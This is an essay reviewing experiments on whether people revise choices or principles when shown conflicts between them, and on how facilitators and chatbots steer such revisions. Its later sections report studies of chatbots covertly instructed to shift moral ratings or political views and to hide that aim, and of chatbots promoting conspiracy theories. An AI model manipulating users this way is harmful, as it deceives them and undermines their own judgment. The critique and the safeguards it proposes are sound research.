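Participants first saw 18 rules, illustrated with coloured circles that stood for gambles. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. If a participant let the transitivity rule choose, and then chose A over B and B over C, she would automatically get A rather than C. The researchers paid each participant for one decision picked at random, so endorsing a bad rule could cost her money.

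Six of the rules were standard ones. Besides transitivity and independence, they were:

- Irrelevant alternatives. Someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when C is not on offer.
- Stochastic dominance. If one gamble gives a better chance than another of winning more than any given amount, choose it.
- Branch independence. If two gambles share a part, replacing that part with something else they share should not change the choice.
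- Consistency. Make the same choice each time the same two gambles appear.

Another six were control rules, each the opposite of a standard one. Under the control for transitivity, someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose C over A. The last six were meaningless and helped to disguise the pairs. Anyone who agreed with whatever the researchers showed them, or who wanted to avoid making decisions, would have endorsed the controls as well. But participants endorsed the standard rules about 85 percent of the time and the controls only about 10 percent.

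Second, participants made 33 choices between gambles, which the researchers had picked because people tend to break the rules when choosing between them. Endorsing a rule did not help people follow it. Participants who had endorsed a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, participants saw each of their conflicts on a separate screen, with the rule, their choices and an explanation of how the two differed. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing:

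| Response to the conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Control rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict | 37% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% |

When people resolved a conflict with a standard rule, they kept the rule nearly four times out of five, whereas they usually dropped a control rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, though they decline to say that violations are mistakes in general.

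The control rules are the best feature of the design. If participants had revised their choices only because a screen told them they had broken a rule, they would have done so about as often for a bad rule. But these controls are absurd, and a participant who wants to look sensible can tell which rules a researcher would approve of. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that neutral controls would be better where researchers can devise them. Herweg and colleagues also report the criticism that absurd rules make the standard rules beside them look better.

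### Asking people to reconsider answers that already agree

Nielsen and Rehbeck asked participants to reconsider only where there was a conflict, because they expected extra screens to tire people. So they can't tell how often people would have changed an answer just because they were asked to reconsider. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, had checked for this in a survey of 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments.

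Their students chose between the same investments several times, displayed in different ways, and never saw an abstract rule. One screen might show an investment as two stages, each with its own 50 percent chances, and another might show only the overall chance of each final income. If a student's choices differed, the researchers put both on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations or the choices should be the same. About half the time, they asked the same question about a pair of choices that already agreed (a "placebo revision").

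The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later changed 46 percent of their conflicting pairs to make them consistent, but only 1.9 percent of the placebo pairs to make them conflict. So the question alone did not make people change their answers at random, though it could still have pushed them towards matching answers. As with Luptakova and colleagues' side-by-side cases, only pairs that really differ could show whether it did.

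By the end of the second session, inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 percent of those possible, and circular choices like the one among gambles A, B and C had fallen from 38.1 to 5.3 percent. The exception was the rule that a later investment decision should not depend on whether the person has already turned down a safe option. Students broke it 13.9 percent of the time at the start and 14.2 percent at the end. They may have thought that a safe income they had given up was relevant to how much risk to take next.

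Benjamin and colleagues also asked students for their reasons. When students changed a choice, 46 percent of their answers were that they had made a mistake at first, and 38 percent were that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The researchers count both as support for the rule, but only the first fits the view that revisions correct mistakes. The second would be expected if people were constructing their preferences during the survey.

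The second session gives some evidence about whether the revisions lasted. Students began it with fewer inconsistencies than they had at the start of the first session, but more than they had at the end. Their unrevised choices in the two sessions agreed 68.1 percent of the time, and their revised choices agreed 72.2 percent of the time. If students had removed their inconsistencies in an arbitrary direction each time, their revised choices should not have agreed more often than their unrevised ones, though the gain was only about four points.

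### Two rules out of six

Nielsen and Rehbeck pooled their six rules, so rules tested with more gambles and people who broke more rules counted for more. Bayle and colleagues used the same data to compare each standard rule with its own control, giving equal weight to everyone who had broken a rule. People corrected their choices significantly more often for the standard rule than for its control when the rule was transitivity or irrelevant alternatives. For independence, stochastic dominance, branch independence and consistency, the difference could be due to chance.

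This is a fair warning against general claims, but it doesn't mean that people corrected only two kinds of violation. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's data, participants changed their choices in 79 percent of their 52 conflicts with the consistency rule, the highest rate of all. The comparison with the opposite rule fails because so few people had endorsed that rule that it produced only seven conflicts. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a larger sample.

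Nielsen and Rehbeck themselves provide much stronger evidence about independence. They ran a simpler version of their experiment online with 500 people, using only independence and its control for the main comparison. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31 percent of conflicts and to fit the opposite of independence in 31 percent as well, so their revisions were not due to the particular appeal of independence.

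Bayle and colleagues then ran their own online experiment with 451 people in the United States, testing only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. On average, people who had endorsed the rule and broken it corrected 21 percent of their violations, compared with 7 percent for the control. So the effect exists for this rule, but most violations went uncorrected. Seventy-eight percent had endorsed the rule and 51 percent its opposite, so at least 29 percent must have endorsed both. People who endorse both have either misunderstood one of the rules or don't take their endorsement very seriously, so we can't infer much from how they respond when told they have broken one.

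### Counting people who never accepted the rule

Herweg and colleagues made more changes to the design. They thought that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the standard rules look too attractive and had given people too little reason to reject them. At the University of Bonn, 237 people took part in their main experiment, which tested four rules: stochastic dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a version of consistency that requires people to treat two gambles with the same chances and prizes alike. The main changes were these:

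- There were no control rules, so nothing absurd stood beside the standard ones.
- The researchers called the rules "choice assistants" rather than "decision rules". They told participants what the assistant would have chosen, but not that their own choices were inconsistent with it.
- They picked gambles that give people a reason to break the rules, such as avoiding regret, and displayed them so that people could see which prizes they might miss.
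- Everyone revisited every rule and the choices related to it, whether or not they conflicted, and saw all the choices for a rule together. Someone who had broken a rule twice could take that as a sign that she didn't want it.

On average, participants endorsed the rules 61 percent of the time, ranging from 83 percent for stochastic dominance to 40 percent for branch independence. Endorsing a rule again made no difference to whether they followed it.

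The researchers classified a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and changed her choices to fit it, and as intentional if she ended up not endorsing the rule and still broke it. They counted each person's responses to each rule as one case, for a total of 948. About a quarter of the cases were violations that clearly fit one of the two classes, and roughly 70 percent of these were intentional.

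Herweg and colleagues were also able to classify about 45 percent of participants. They report that 52 percent of this group intentionally broke at least one rule, 24 percent made only mistakes, and 24 percent broke no rules. The clearly intentional violators were therefore about 23 percent of all participants. The unclassified participants included people who corrected one violation and defended another, which is a sensible way to respond to two different rules.

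The most important difference from Nielsen and Rehbeck is in who counts. Herweg and colleagues included people who had never endorsed the rule, and only 29 percent of the intentional violations involved a change of mind about the rule. When they left out everyone who had not endorsed it at the start, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule. The table compares the two experiments, taking only the cases where people clearly either gave up the rule or corrected their choices, and shows the share who ended up without the rule:

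| Rule | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues, people who first endorsed the rule | Herweg and colleagues, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 42% | 13% | 45% |
| Transitivity | 7% | 43% | 73% |
| Consistency (defined differently) | 0% | 45% | 75% |
| Branch independence | 0% | 63% | 91% |

Herweg and colleagues are right to include people who reject a rule from the start, because they want to know whether the rules are a good standard of rationality for people in general. But someone who never accepted a rule has no principle–verdict conflict when she breaks it, so the middle column is the right one for a case like Dana's. In that column, people who endorsed stochastic dominance mostly corrected their choices. People who endorsed the other three rules were divided closely enough that the differences could be due to chance.

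People in Bonn gave up transitivity far more often than people in Ohio, and the reason is unclear. The display of the gambles does not seem to explain it. When Herweg and colleagues tested another 112 people with the plainer display that Nielsen and Rehbeck had used, the intentional shares for transitivity, consistency and branch independence stayed high, between 71 and 87 percent. The missing control rules, or Herweg and colleagues' new label or more exact wording, could explain why fewer people endorsed the rules to begin with. Seeing all the choices together, and not reading that they were inconsistent, could explain why more people who had endorsed a rule later dropped it. The gambles also gave people better reasons to drop it. Since the researchers changed all of this at once, only an experiment that varies one feature at a time could show how much each contributed.

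### Rejecting a rule or failing to follow it

As with Gilboa's test, a participant who changes nothing may not have understood. Nielsen and Rehbeck admit they can't reliably distinguish people who reject a rule from people who don't understand it, and their results show signs of both.

Participants made no revision in 17 percent of their conflicts with transitivity, but in 47 percent of those with independence and 49 percent of those with stochastic dominance. The last figure is odd because 90 percent of participants endorsed stochastic dominance, more than any other rule. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to recognise violations of independence and stochastic dominance because these rules combine several gambles into one. But they also interpret violations of independence as a considered rejection of the rule, in line with Slovic and Tversky. Each explanation could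 be true of some people, but the same refusal to revise can't be evidence for both.

An accident of design in Herweg and colleagues' experiment shows how much it matters whether people can easily see which gamble is better. One gamble gave a 20 percent chance of €30, a 42 percent chance of €9 and otherwise nothing. The other differed only in giving a 38 percent chance of €9. Written like this, the first is plainly better. In the main experiment, the prizes were not grouped, and 52 percent of participants broke stochastic dominance at least once. When the researchers listed each gamble's prizes in order, none of the 112 participants did. The ordered list also hid which prizes people might miss out on, so it could have reduced violations by removing a reason for regret as well as by reducing confusion. But participants in the main experiment who had endorsed the rule mostly corrected their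 choices once they saw the conflict, which suggests that many had not noticed which gamble was better.

Some people may have left conflicts unresolved just because they were tired. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment where participants paid a dollar if they wanted to choose for themselves, they left 33 percent of their first conflicts unresolved and 65 percent of their last. A researcher who counted the late ones as principled refusals would misclassify many of them.

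Revising a choice to fit a rule also doesn't prove that someone understood the rule. In the online experiment on independence, Nielsen and Rehbeck gave participants a test of whether they stop to check answers that seem obvious but are wrong. People who scored below average changed their choices to fit the rule in 36 percent of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17 percent. People who scored above average did each about equally often (27 and 30 percent). The people best able to follow the reasoning were therefore not the ones most inclined to call their choices mistakes. The low scorers may have found the choices hard and welcomed a rule to guide them, or they may have deferred to it.

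Before asking whether a participant wants to keep a rule, the researcher could check that she understands it by giving her two new gambles and paying her for correctly saying which one to choose under the rule. If she can do this and still leaves the conflict between her choices and the rule unresolved, she is probably not confused about the rule. Benjamin and colleagues used a simpler method and asked students for their reasons. When students kept choices that differed, 57 percent of their answers were that the situations were different enough to justify it, and 25 percent were that some options were equally good. Students who gave the first reason were rejecting the rule for that case, whereas those who gave the second were only reporting indifference.

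### From gambles to moral questions

In all these experiments, people who had endorsed a rule were no better at following it than people who had not. This makes it less surprising that Grassini and colleagues found no link between people's principles for AI and their judgments of matching scenarios. If people can't reliably apply a rule about gambles when they have money at stake, a mismatch between their principles and their judgments in a moral survey is weak evidence that they endorsed those principles insincerely.

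Control rules would also work in moral surveys, perhaps better than with gambles. Dana's researcher could show some participants the opposite of Dana's principle, that an AI assistant should question adults' decisions about their own lives before carrying them out. Many reasonable people believe this, so it would be a plausible control. If participants who endorse it revise their verdicts to fit it as often as Dana's group revise theirs, the confrontation is making people conform to whichever principle they endorsed.

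The tendency to keep the rule is much less likely to carry over to moral cases. Most of these gambles involve small sums, and people may hardly care which they get, so they can easily change a choice. It would be far harder for someone to decide that a surgeon may kill one patient to save five. The rules also differ from most moral principles because they only require a person's choices to be consistent. Transitivity doesn't determine whether A is better than B, whereas Dana's principle specifies what the assistant should do.

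The coverage claim is also much easier to deny in Dana's case than in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. Whether three choices form a circle is almost a matter of arithmetic, and only someone like the regretful gambler, who thinks that A means something different beside B than beside C, could easily deny it. A moral experiment would therefore need to let people deny the coverage claim, in addition to the options Nielsen and Rehbeck offered.

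Games in which one player's choice affects what others earn are closer to moral questions. In *Mistakes versus Preferences in Games*, Tosun and Navarro-Martinez adapted the three-stage design to two such games, with 450 players in each experiment and real payments. In a public goods game, players decide how much of their money to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiply and share out equally. Suppose four players have $10 each and the researchers double the pot. Every dollar a player puts in returns 50 cents to each of the four, so she loses 50 cents on it whatever the others do, while the group gains a dollar. One rule was to contribute nothing, which earns each player the most, and another was to contribute everything, which earns the group the most.

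*Mistakes versus Preferences in Economic Games*, a summary of the same research, reports that players broke the first rule in 77 percent of their initial choices by contributing something. Only 4 percent of these violations were mistakes, meaning that players rarely changed a contribution to fit the rule after seeing the conflict. The other experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do better by acting selfishly but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate. Players broke the corresponding rule in 31 percent of choices, and 21 percent of these violations were mistakes.

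Tosun and Navarro-Martinez conclude that most departures from self-interest in these games are preferences. That seems right, since it would be strange to say that people who share their money have misunderstood the game. But the percentages include players who never endorsed the selfish rule, so they can't be compared directly with Nielsen and Rehbeck's. The second rule, to contribute everything, allows a test closer to Dana's situation, because the researchers also showed players where their choices conflicted with it. A player who endorses this rule but keeps half her money can either drop the rule or treat her selfishness as a mistake and contribute the rest.

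## How facilitators steer participants, and what limits it

Nielsen and Rehbeck told participants that their choices broke a rule, whereas Herweg and colleagues told theirs only which choices would have followed the rule. This difference may partly explain why the two experiments had such different results. Anyone who confronts people with a conflict has to make decisions like this, and each one can steer participants toward giving up one answer rather than the other, even if the facilitator doesn't intend it.

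### Where a facilitator can steer

Suppose one facilitator thinks Dana should keep her principle against second-guessing, and another thinks she should keep her verdict that the assistant should raise savings first. They could follow the same outline and still lead her to different answers:

- Choosing the case. To undermine the principle, a facilitator can describe a user with no savings and a bad day behind them. To protect it, the facilitator can describe someone who has planned to leave for a year and is tired of being asked about it.
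- Asserting that the principle covers the case. If the facilitator states as a fact that raising savings is second-guessing, Dana may never think of denying it.
- Wording the conflict. "You would let an assistant question an adult's decision" and "your principle would let an assistant help someone ruin themselves" describe the same conflict.
- Ordering the options. A form can list a changed verdict first and put "leave the conflict" at the bottom.
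- Commenting. The facilitator can praise one answer, or ask Dana for her reasons only when she gives the other.
- Deciding when to stop. The facilitator can keep asking until Dana gives the answer they favour, then thank her and move on.

A facilitator can have a large effect by choosing when to stop, even without saying anything persuasive. Suppose Dana has a 20 percent chance of switching each time someone asks her to reconsider. If the facilitator asks up to three times and stops as soon as she switches, the chance that she switches rises from 20 percent to about 49 percent (1 − 0.8³).

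Not all of this influence is objectionable. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. If a facilitator tells Dana that rash resignations often cost people months of income, she can ask whether that is true, but she can't assess a case the facilitator decided not to show her. Even honest persuasion matters if the organisers want to report what the public thinks, because the result may partly reflect the facilitator's views.

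### Rokeach's experiments on freedom and equality

In the late 1960s the psychologist Milton Rokeach began a series of experiments in which he pointed out an apparent inconsistency in students' values and told them what it meant. His student David McLellan describes the main one in a doctoral thesis, *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (McLellan, 1974). It went roughly like this:

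1. Students at Michigan State University ranked 18 values by their importance to themselves, then guessed how other students there would rank them.
2. They saw a table of the average rankings of 298 fellow students, with freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenter said this suggested that students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's.
3. They compared their own rankings with the table, and said whether they sympathised with the civil rights movement and had taken part in it.
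4. They saw another table, in which all groups valued freedom highly, opponents of civil rights valued equality very little, and activists valued it even more than freedom. The experimenter suggested that the opponents might be indifferent to other people's freedom.
5. They compared their rankings with these figures too, and said which of their own rankings they were satisfied with.

A control group only ranked the values. Rokeach tested both groups again after three weeks, three to five months, and 15 to 17 months. The students who had gone through the procedure generally ranked freedom and equality higher than before, while the control group did not show the same change. At the two later follow-ups, the students' racial attitudes had also become more egalitarian than the control group's. For up to 21 months, the students were significantly more likely to take actions such as joining the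 NAACP, a civil rights organisation.

Rokeach thought most students changed their rankings because they saw themselves as fair-minded and were dissatisfied to find that their rankings did not fit this. But the experimenter had supplied something very like a coverage claim, namely that ranking freedom far above equality means caring mainly about one's own freedom. A student could have replied, though nothing in the procedure suggested it, that she meant everyone's freedom and ranked equality lower because she thought it would follow from that freedom.

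McLellan tested how much the experimenter's interpretation mattered. He assigned students at random to the full procedure, to one of three versions with a part missing, or to a control group, and 287 of them ranked the values again four weeks later. A lower number means that they considered equality more important:

| Version | Average rank of equality |
|---|---|
| Full procedure | 7.55 |
| Without ranking their own values during the session | 8.60 |
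| Without the experimenter's interpretation | 9.17 |
| Without figures on other students | 9.14 |
| Control group | 9.42 |

The full procedure raised equality's ranking by almost two places compared with the control group. Students who saw the same figures but had to interpret them for themselves hardly differed from the control group. Students seem to have done little about any inconsistency in their values unless somebody told them what the figures meant.

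McLellan thinks people avoid uncomfortable discoveries about themselves and need the experimenter's help to make them. He also argues, fairly, that students were not just following a suggestion, because the interpretation did not work without the figures on other students. But the full procedure also implied that students who ranked equality low were like selfish people. The results therefore fit both McLellan's explanation and the possibility that students moved equality up to avoid seeming selfish.

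In two other experiments that McLellan reviews, researchers tried to steer participants in a chosen direction, with different results. In one, the researcher used a version of the procedure to try to make Black students more militant. Their rankings differed from a control group's immediately afterwards but not three or six weeks later, and McLellan attributes the immediate difference to demand effects. In the other, students read part of a speech urging them to place more value on "a world of beauty". They ranked it higher afterwards, and those who were tested again a month later still did. McLellan argues that the speech worked by making students notice a gap between their values and their view of themselves. But it was also an ordinary persuasive message, so a lasting change in values does not require a neutral facilitator.

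The obvious ethical objection is that the students had not agreed to let anyone change their values. McLellan told them he was studying how values and attitudes relate. When he called them back, he said he had modified the tests in response to their comments, and the feedback sheet he gave them at the end did not mention that he had expected their values to change. They could withdraw at any time, but they didn't know that taking part might change their values.

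McLellan argues that an experimenter can probably move people only towards standards they already accept, which would limit the harm. This seems too reassuring, because people accept many standards and the experimenter chooses which one to appeal to. A student who thinks of herself as fair-minded may also think of herself as independent, and a different experimenter could have told her that ranking equality highly shows too little respect for people's choices. All of McLellan's versions were designed to make participants rank equality and freedom higher, so we can't tell from them whether trying to lower those rankings would have worked just as well.

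### A chatbot with instructions to change moral judgments

A chatbot can follow instructions that participants never see. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a poorly performing relative. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again.

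For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act with the participant. Its instructions described it as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach", but told it to lower ratings above 5, raise ratings below 5, and never reveal which it was doing. They also told it to ask about people's reasons, offer comparisons and end each turn with a question. For the other four acts, a different chatbot talked about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

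| | Before | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot tried to raise the rating (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot tried to lower the rating (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the influence, but they did not ask participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds. Participants could have noticed an attempt at persuasion and still found the two chatbots about equally convincing.

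A more serious problem is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where regression to the mean would take them anyway. Ratings in the neutral condition started near the middle on average, so they could not show how far extreme ratings would have moved without persuasion.

Teng and colleagues reply to this in their supplement, where they separate the neutral acts whose ratings started above 5 from those whose ratings started below it. The ratings of these acts did not change significantly over the five-minute chat, while the ratings the chatbot targeted did. This is good evidence that the immediate shift was more than regression to the mean. Part of the shift could still come from spending five minutes thinking about the act, since the neutral chats were about something else. A better control would be a chatbot that discussed the same act without trying to move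 the rating.

The reply is much weaker for the two-week result. Between the end of the chat and the follow-up, ratings of the neutral acts that had started high fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two sets narrowed. Suppose both sets start at 7.5. The chatbot lowers one to 7.0, where it stays, and the other falls to 7.0 over the next two weeks. This would produce the pattern they report, even though the chatbot made no difference to the ratings at two weeks. To show a lasting effect, they would have to compare the change from the first rating to the last with the change in neutral acts that started equally high or low.

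### How much influence lasts

A much larger experiment suggests that covert influence can be weak. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved views by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved them by 21.

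Velez and colleagues point out that chatbots can't force people into persuasive conversations, so experiments that assign people to have one probably overstate the political danger. That reassurance does not apply to moral consultations such as Dana's, because she has agreed to discuss the exact question on which the facilitator might influence her. Her interview therefore resembles the open conversation in its focus, even if the facilitator's aims are as hidden as the covert chatbot's.

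A facilitator may steer participants without aiming to. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. For one dilemma, some participants first spent up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as a "thinking partner", while others read a fixed text of AI-generated considerations. The chatbots' instructions named no values and told them not to recommend anything. Even so, participants who had talked to a chatbot afterwards gave more priority to values concerned with their own interests, such as achievement, relative to values concerned with other people. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and all three chatbots shifted people in much the same direction.

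The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. An interviewer who records Dana's revision at the end of the conversation could therefore mistake a temporary shift in emphasis for a considered change of mind.

Asking Dana again a month later would expose a shift like this one but would not rule out steering, because deliberate persuasion can also last. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) covers experiments in which chatbots argued for political positions. David Rand, a senior author of the research, said that around half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. If Dana's new answer doesn't last, she probably hadn't discovered a settled view. If it does, she may have discovered one, or the facilitator may have persuaded her. A researcher has to vary the facilitator to distinguish these two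 explanations.

### Participants who try to please the researcher

Economists and political scientists have measured how large demand effects can be by telling participants what the researchers expect. Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth did this for 11 standard tasks in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018) and estimated bounds that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson repeated five political experiments with more than 12,000 participants. Telling participants the purpose of the experiment did not change the results, and even paying them to confirm the researchers' expectations did not consistently change them.

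These results are reassuring about ordinary surveys, where participants may not know how to help the researcher even if they want to. In a confrontation, they can work this out much more easily. The facilitator tells Dana that her answers conflict and offers her a chance to change them, so she can guess that the facilitator would welcome a change.

A researcher could measure demand effects by telling some participants that most people are expected to revise their answers and others that most are expected to keep them. If the two groups revise about equally often, demand effects are probably small. The same method can test for pressure towards a particular revision, by telling some participants that the researchers expect them to keep the principle and others that they are expected to keep their verdict on the case.

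### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The simplest safeguard is to give every possible response equal prominence, including adding an exception, denying that the principle applies and leaving the conflict unresolved. People do use such options: Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left more than a third of their conflicts with standard rules unresolved. Researchers should also randomize the order of the options so they can check whether it affects the answers. But equal prominence won't help much if the facilitator has already told Dana which answer looks selfish.

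Asking people to revisit answers that already agree makes it less obvious which ones the researcher considers faulty. Herweg and colleagues did this with every rule, and Benjamin and colleagues did it with their placebo revisions. This makes the survey longer, but a researcher can limit the added length by including only a random sample of the consistent answers.

Participants could also choose the cases, as members of online communities do when they write their own for PolicyCraft. This prevents a researcher from picking only cases that damage one principle. However, someone who likes her principle may pick only cases it handles well and never see its problems. It seems better to combine cases participants propose with others drawn at random from a large pool, and to report whether the two sets lead to different revisions. There is little evidence so far on how much difference this makes.

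If the facilitator is a chatbot, the organisers can publish its instructions. The best evidence for this comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In their experiment, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Everyone used the same chatbot, but they received different information about it:

| What participants were told | Average shift on a 100-point scale |
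|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| That it was an AI | 13.1 |
| That it was an AI, with its aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no real difference, probably because almost everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Telling people the chatbot's aim and instructions roughly halved the effect. A more general warning may also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies (3,208 participants in total) of a warning that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and to give selective information.

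The participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the chatbot's instructions just before they talked to it. Publishing the instructions in an appendix would let critics check the procedure but do little for participants who never read it. Disclosure also has to be complete, because an extract from the Hong Kong chatbot's instructions could have truthfully described it as polite, evidence-based and respectful while leaving out the order to move people's ratings. Even complete instructions would not have warned participants in Rahman and colleagues' study of any leaning, because the instructions contained none.

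An AI company may prefer rules that are cheap to follow or that make its product look good, so hiring an independent facilitator removes one reason to steer participants. However, an independent facilitator may still favor one answer to the moral question. Replacing one company's chatbot with another's does not help either if they share a bias, as the three chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' study seem to have done.

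Human facilitators have leanings too, but a chatbot may be better at steering participants. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, selected persuaders and elite debaters, four of them world champions. A consultation that uses chatbots because they are cheap and consistent should therefore check for steering at least as carefully as one that uses people.

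### Facilitators who lean in opposite directions

The strongest test of steering is to assign participants at random to facilitators with opposite leanings and compare the participants' final positions. In Dana's case, one facilitator would favour the principle and the other the verdict. Both would have to follow the consultation's rules, so they could not hide options or lie about the case. The test would measure how far those rules protect participants from a facilitator's preference.

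Suppose two consultations each recruit 400 people who have Dana's conflict, and assign 200 to each facilitator. The results, with made-up numbers, are:

| Consultation and facilitator | Changed the verdict | Dropped or amended the principle | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, favours the principle | 24% | 46% | 30% |
| North, favours the verdict | 18% | 52% | 30% |
| South, favours the principle | 55% | 15% | 30% |
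| South, favours the verdict | 15% | 55% | 30% |

In both consultations, 70 percent of participants changed one of their answers whichever facilitator they had, so steering can be measured here only by comparing how many changed a given answer with each facilitator. In the South, 55 percent changed their verdict with the facilitator who favoured the principle and 15 percent with the other, so at least 40 percent of people would have changed it with the first but not with the second. If the organisers had used only the first facilitator, they would have reported that most people gave up their verdict. With only the second, they would have reported that most gave up or amended the principle.

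The gap in the North is only 6 points, which is encouraging but doesn't yet prove that steering is small. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the true gap could be as large as 14 points, or there could be none. With 800 in each group, the margin would be about 4 points. The organisers should decide beforehand how large a gap they would accept, because otherwise they can call any result acceptable once they have seen it.

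Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on factual beliefs in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In it, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The chatbots substantially raised or lowered belief, depending on their instructions. Participants trusted AI more after talking to a chatbot that promoted the theory, so their satisfaction didn't show that it had treated them well.

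When Costello and colleagues told the chatbots to give only accurate information, the ones promoting conspiracies became much less effective, so rules for facilitators can evidently limit steering. This rule would probably protect Dana less, since a facilitator could lead her to either answer by emphasising different true facts about savings, stress and freedom.

The test should record how sure people are of each answer as well as which one they give up. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested a chatbot instructed to strengthen or weaken people's political views. The chatbot lowered people's confidence in their views, for up to 21 days, but did not raise it. If moral interviews work the same way, a facilitator may succeed mainly by making participants doubt the answer the facilitator dislikes. Two facilitators with opposing views could then leave people equally unsure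 of different answers, even if few people formally revised any.

Two facilitators may also get similar results because they share a bias. If both make the user sound desperate when they describe the resignation, they may lead everyone to give up the principle and get identical results. A third group could work through the conflict on a written form, with no conversation. The form's wording can also steer people, but a large difference between its results and those of the two interviews would at least show that the interviews had some influence of their own.

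The same design can measure whether a safeguard works. The organisers of the South consultation could run it again and show half of the participants the facilitator's instructions before the interview. If the gap stayed at 40 points among participants who hadn't seen the instructions but fell to 20 among those who had, disclosure would have halved the steering. The organisers could test equal prominence, randomly drawn cases and a limit on repeated questions in the same way. They could also interview everyone again a month later to see whether the gap had closed.
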